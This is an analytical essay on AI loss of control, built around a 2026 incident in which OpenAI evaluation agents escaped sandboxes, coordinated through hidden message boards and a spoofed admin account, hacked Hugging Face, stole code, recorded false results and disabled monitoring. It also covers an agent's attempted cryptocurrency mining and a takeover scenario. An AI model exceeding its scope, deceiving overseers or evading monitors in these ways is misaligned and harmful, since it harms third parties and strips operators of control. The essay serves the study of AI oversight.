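Some of Anthropic's paused training environments had to wait for human review. However, in earlier checks, reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed environments as false positives, which kept those environments in training longer than they should have been. The company was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

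The second pause at OpenAI lasted 11 days. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents search its research environments for weaknesses. The agents found ways out of virtual machines and a hidden channel for communicating with each other, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences before resuming training on October 1, and it made such tests part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed. OpenAI will not resume training the model that had contacted the chatbot.

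The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards for its products, but they had not verified the fixes as of October 22.

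OpenAI has restarted training its frontier models, now in an "offline world" of stored web pages where they can practise browsing without touching live sites. Some outside network connections remain because staff need them to run and monitor the experiments. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would be or published a standard for lifting the restriction, so nobody outside the company can tell when it should end.

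## The conditions under which an operator loses control

OpenAI paused its frontier training in September 2026 and resumed it eleven days later, so it could still stop and start those runs. People who have studied the July attack disagree on whether the company also controlled its agents then, partly because they define loss of control differently.

### What the definitions count

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, uses a strict definition of loss of control, under which AI systems must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The July attack probably does not meet this definition. OpenAI had to rebuild a whole cluster of machines, but its staff began to stop the agents within hours of an alert. Hugging Face had also locked the agents out of its systems on July 13, six days before that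 alert, so someone could limit them even while their operator could not.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and builds on the difference between control that is "extremely costly" to regain and control that is "impossible" to regain. An operator can prepare for the first case, for example by deciding in advance which data centres it would switch off. In the second case, the loss of control is permanent, although it need not end in extinction, and only prevention would have helped.

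*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes loss of control in similar terms, as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The description covers one system or many, and accidents as well as intended outcomes. It does not specify to whom the path must be clear. On July 12, OpenAI did not know that anything was wrong and so had no plan for ending it, but its staff found a path once they investigated.

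The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, published a broader definition in September. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), control is lost when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The loss does not have to be permanent or expensive to reverse, so the period from July 8 to July 19 fits this definition fairly well. In its announcement, the panel is more cautious about the incident itself, finding that three conditions that could lead to a loss of control came together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

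Other definitions are broader still or allow for degrees. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asks whether the operator can still prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) discusses that definition and notes that the institute grades warnings from 0 to 5 and that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event.

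The table applies these definitions to the GitHub post from OpenAI's long-running agent, the July attack, and a hypothetical copy of a model that nobody can find or stop. The classifications are inferences from the wording.

| Definition | GitHub post that OpenAI soon closed | July attack | Copy that nobody can find or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Probably not | Yes |
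| Singapore Consensus | No | Arguably, until staff found a way to end it | Yes |
| UN panel | Probably not | Yes, until responders stopped the agents | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Arguably, because others had read the results | Yes | Yes |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* | Arguably, if OpenAI could not have predicted it | Yes | Yes |

Any count of loss-of-control incidents depends heavily on the definition used. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, recorded 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7, according to Hindustan Times. This was slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. That is about 340 in a month, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes its loss-of-control scenarios as hypothetical. Some of the summer's increase may also reflect better reporting, because OpenAI and Anthropic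 both disclosed incidents within those 30 days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to address the risk of losing control before an incident occurs. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks, including loss of control, and keep reducing them until they are acceptable. A provider therefore cannot delay this work by arguing that the events of July did not count as a loss of control. But the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models rather than to AI systems, and much of what went wrong in July was outside the model, in the package store and the impossible tasks. The UN panel likewise finds that the challenge for governance is moving from models to agents.

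*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that most work on the subject never explains what control is, so readers cannot tell what an operator would lose. One answer is to add a deadline to the panel's wording, so that an operator has control only if it can act in time to prevent serious harm, which an investigator can check against a timeline of events.

### The condition on time

To keep control once agents deviate, an operator has to detect the deviation, decide what to do and stop the agents before they do serious harm:

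T(detect) + T(decide) + T(stop) < T(harm).

Each T is a length of time, and both sides of the inequality are measured from the start of the deviation. OpenAI published the times needed to apply the inequality to the events of July. Times in the table are measured from the first confirmed message on the rebuilt package store.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed message | July 8, 16:01 | 0 |
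| Hugging Face server returns internal data | July 11, 04:38 | 60.6 |
| First agent command on a Hugging Face server | July 11, 16:07 | 72.1 |
| Agents download private source code | July 13, 00:50 | 104.8 |
| Alert that leads to discovery | July 19, 12:03 | 260.0 |
| Responders begin to stop the evaluation | July 19, 17:37 | 265.6 |
| Responders delete the administrator account from July 19 | July 20, 00:55 | 272.9 |

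Detection took 260 hours, the decision 5.6 hours and the stop at least 7.3 hours, for a total of about 273 hours. The agents obtained internal data from another company after only 61 hours. If deciding and stopping had taken just as long, an alert would have had to arrive by about 15:45 on July 10, almost nine days earlier than it did, to prevent that first disclosure.

The result does not depend much on which harm counts as serious. If the first serious harm was the theft of source code rather than the first disclosure, OpenAI had 105 hours instead of 61, but the alert still came six and a half days after the theft.

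The choice of starting point matters more. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on June 27, about two weeks before any data left Hugging Face. If we measure from the first message board in May, detection was early enough, and the failure was in the decision. A decision to let agents continue extends T(decide) until somebody reconsiders.

The condition failed again on July 19, after the alert. Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Almost four hours after it, they gained full control of a machine that the package store ran on, and responders had not yet begun to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects a decision within 30 minutes for its most serious alerts. A decision that fast would have come before either event.

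A large fleet also leaves the operator less time than a single agent does. Suppose 700 agents start to deviate at once, and each would take 700 hours on average to do serious harm. If they work independently and the harm is equally likely at any moment, the first harm occurs after an average of 700/700 = 1 hour. An operator that needs 90 minutes to detect, decide and stop is too late with probability

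1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 78%.

With a single agent, the same 90 minutes would be too long only about 0.2% of the time. In practice, agents may need less time if they share discoveries and more if they duplicate each other's work.

The operator also has to meet the deadline reliably, and one success does not show that it can. An operator that meets the deadline in 20 out of 20 drills could still have a true failure rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The drills may also be easier than a real incident, in which nobody knows beforehand what to look for.

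### Where control breaks down

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses a method from safety engineering that treats control as a loop. The controller receives information and chooses an action, something carries the action out, and the system responds. Control can fail at any of these steps, and each kind of failure occurred in the summer of 2026.

| What fails | Example |
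|---|---|
| The controller has correct information and chooses an unsafe action | On June 27, staff identified the message board and advised that the evaluation could continue |
| The information is false or late | Agents recorded false results for some of their commands |
| Nothing carries out the correct action | On September 20, a training run that should have stopped automatically kept going |
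| The system receives the action and does not respond as expected | OpenAI rebuilt the package store, and within three days agents were exchanging messages in it again |

An operator that improves only its monitoring therefore addresses one part of the loop. Several conditions can make such failures more likely or keep the operator from correcting them.

**Agents may act in places the operator does not watch.** Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Techdirt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board to work on tasks together. Searching OpenAI's package store would not have revealed those messages. OpenAI apparently knew of the case months before the public did.

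**The operator cannot tell which agents are deviating.** It knows that something is wrong but has to risk stopping too few agents or too many. False identities make the deviating agents harder to pick out. On the wiki, agents created an account with the administrator's name, but with one letter replaced by a Cyrillic one that would have looked the same to a person reading the page.

**The operator has no authority where the agents act.** OpenAI could end its own evaluation, but it needed the owners to switch off a program on Hugging Face's servers or delete a page from somebody else's wiki. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their coding agents, to run malicious code. If one of them had run it, the code would have kept running on a stranger's computer even if the institute had stopped its agent immediately.

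**The agents can alter the controls.** According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. With the monitor off, T(detect) in the time condition has no upper limit, and a fast response to alerts is useless because no alert arrives. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident advises companies to assume that models may attack the control environment. Operators therefore need at least one way of stopping the agents that the agents cannot reach.

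**The operator cannot afford to stop.** An operator may have a working switch and still be unwilling to use it. If p is the probability of harm, H the size of the harm, C the cost of stopping and s the share of the harm that falls on the operator, a purely self-interested operator stops only when

s × p × H > C.

Suppose stopping a fleet of agents would cost its operator $20 million, and letting it run carries a 50% chance of $100 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so stopping is worthwhile for society as a whole. But if the operator bears only 10% of the damage, its own expected loss is $5 million, so it will let the agents continue.

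Dependence has a similar effect because it raises C. Hindustan Times reports that India's central bank has proposed requiring banks to be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model. A bank could install these controls and later be unable to process payments without the agents. Researchers call this passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust, without any agent having to resist them.

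**Copies are running outside the operator's systems.** If an agent copies its model to a machine that the operator cannot reach, locking the original does not stop the copy. The Singapore Consensus recommends tracking the abilities that would make this possible, including autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. A copy would also need computing power and a way to receive instructions or data. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and to open connections through which an outside server could reach a protected machine. Money and a hidden connection would both help an escaped copy keep running, although neither attempt involved the model copying itself.

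None of these conditions always causes an operator to lose control. An operator that cannot monitor its agents can still stop them all if its shutdown switch works. An operator with no authority over another company's servers can telephone that company to ask for help. Control is much harder to regain when several conditions hold at once. Agents can cause this themselves, for example by using a stolen login to hide their activity and then to move it elsewhere.

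### What control theory proves and what it leaves open

Rudolf Kalman introduced precise engineering versions of two of these conditions around 1960. A system is observable if an operator can work out its internal state from its outputs over time. It is controllable if the available commands can move it from any state to any other.

Suppose two groups of agents, A and B, are deviating, and the operator can count only the total. Group A doubles every hour and group B stays the same size. If the total is 30 at first and 40 an hour later, then

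a + b = 30 and 2a + b = 40,

so A started with 10 agents and B with 20. Two totals are enough to separate the groups. But if both groups double every hour, the totals are 30, 60 and 120 whether A started with 1 agent or 29. The operator can count forever without learning which group is which. In this example, the system is observable only if the groups grow at different rates. Otherwise the operator needs another measurement, such as a count for each task.

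Suppose the operator's stop command reaches one group of agents, A, but not another, B, perhaps because B runs on someone else's machines. The system is uncontrollable. If B starts with 20 agents and grows by 20% an hour, it has about 1,600 after a day, whatever the operator does. If it shrinks by 20% an hour because the agents run out of budget, fewer than one remains on average after 14 hours. Engineers call the system stabilisable in the shrinking case, because the part that nobody can control dies out. An uncontrollable group is therefore a warning sign, but how serious it is depends on how fast the group grows and what it can do while it runs.

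These results are exact only when the operator knows how the system behaves. Nobody has an equation for a fleet of AI agents, and agents can change what they do when they learn about a control. Observability also shows only that the information exists. The July messages were in folder names in OpenAI's package store, so most of the activity was observable in principle, but nobody was reading them. Controllability requires being able to steer the fleet into every possible state, which is more than an operator needs. The operator has to be able to bring the fleet into a safe state in time.

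The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a related result in 1956, the law of requisite variety, about how many different responses a regulator needs. Suppose a system can suffer D different disturbances, the regulator has R responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. There are then at least D/R different outcomes. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, the regulator must use at least one response for three or more disturbances. That produces at least three outcomes, so the regulator cannot always achieve the one it wants.

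A single switch that stops every agent can be enough for safety, even in a large fleet that Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to make uncontrollable. If each of 30,000 agents can either follow its instructions or deviate, there are 2^30,000 possible patterns, while an operator with one switch has only two responses. But the law applies only when the same response leads to different outcomes for different patterns. A complete stop does not meet that condition, because it leaves no agent running whatever the pattern was.

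The law does apply to an operator that wants to stop the deviating agents and keep the others working. That operator needs a separate yes-or-no decision for every agent, 30,000 in all. If deviation depends on the task, as it partly did in July, one decision for each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks is enough. Labelling jobs by task, model and network access therefore reduces the variety the operator has to match.

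Ashby's law does not prove that more capable agents must escape their operator, or that an operator with enough responses will pick the right one in time. It also treats the disturbances as fixed. The UN panel's main worry is that they will not stay fixed, because safeguards designed today may not work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

### Whether control has already been lost

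Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November 2026 that significant losses of control were already happening. As evidence, Hindustan Times reports, he said that escaped agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure and broken into Hugging Face. He added that the same could easily happen in financial markets.

OpenAI's published record supports the core of this claim. Agents gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines around the package store and kept creating new administrator accounts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists loss of human control over internal infrastructure among the outcomes an AI company should regard as unacceptable, and by that standard the events of July 19 were a loss of control. But the evidence doesn't show that the loss extended to "a large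 part of OpenAI". The company says the attack had no effect on its products or customer data and may have exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure to the internet.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist over long periods, and messages that led other agents away from their goal. It also says its products have safeguards that the evaluation lacked.

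The combination of an impossible task, a persistent agent and messages between agents is less rare if some of these make the others more likely. If each were present in one experiment in ten, independently of the others, all three would coincide in one experiment in 1,000. But an impossible task keeps a persistent agent working, and a longer run gives it more time to find other agents and write to them. If the first two conditions nearly always lead to messages, the combination occurs in about one experiment in 100. If a laboratory also tends to give its hardest tests to its most persistent models, the figure approaches one in ten. Agents started message boards in the old package store, in the rebuilt one and on the wiki, so messages between agents were not rare, though an attack on another company by hundreds of agents may still be rare.

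California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects OpenAI's account. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

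The two sides are partly talking about different things. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the exact route, which ran through several unknown software flaws. But by June 27 its staff knew that agents in this evaluation were using the package store to reach other systems, so they could have foreseen a further escape of some kind.

The complaint also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these cases are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is hard to interpret because the complaint's opening summary does not give OpenAI's definition of a loss of control or the number of runs it searched. If the 80 cases came from millions of runs, such events would be rare for any one agent, but an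 operator running millions of agents would still face them regularly.

The state's account has weaknesses. It says that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert came first, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the other incidents, so the state is asking the court to act on events it cannot yet fully describe. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

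If the state wins, OpenAI would bear more of the cost of such incidents, which raises s in the inequality above. The fines alone might not raise it by much. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 violations would cost the two named defendants $400,000 in total. A court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be a far larger sum.

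Moody, writing in Techdirt, considers "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures important issues. The word suggests an agent that turned against its masters, which draws attention away from the people who set an impossible task or left an evaluation running. The complaint makes a similar point when it dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI.

Even without the word, the problem is more than an ordinary security failure. In July, agents wrote that the attack was outside their scope and continued anyway. The UN panel concludes that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The panel says the difference between these two problems matters because greater competence tends to reduce ordinary mistakes but can make a system with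 a bad goal more effective at pursuing it (Common Dreams, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*).

### How much further it could go

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of a severe loss of control. The UN panel does not predict one, but it also does not take the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

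Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the July attack with Wijk and Greenblatt, is among the more worried. Speaking for herself in late August, she said the incident felt more than halfway from the AI cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Earlier cases typically involved one agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, over 1,000 agents worked on shared projects that outlasted individual runs, and they tried to hide the evidence. She fears that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to attempt a hidden deployment, in which copies of a model keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge.

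Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months. To take over, the hidden agents would also have to compromise the systems meant to find them and draw newer models into the group. The company would have to hand over more and more of its work to these models, and governments and armed forces would have to come to depend on them.

The probability of the whole chain depends heavily on how likely each step is. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chain has a probability of about 33%. At 50% per step, it is about 3%. No experiment has measured these probabilities, and "more than halfway" is a judgement about how serious the incident was, not a measured distance.

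Cotra also points out that the July agents made little effort to hide from people. She thinks agents with the same abilities could have hidden much better if they had been worried about human investigators, and that the next warning may be harder to see. Her six-month estimate covers only the first step of the chain, which a laboratory can check for by comparing the running copies of its models with the ones it has approved.
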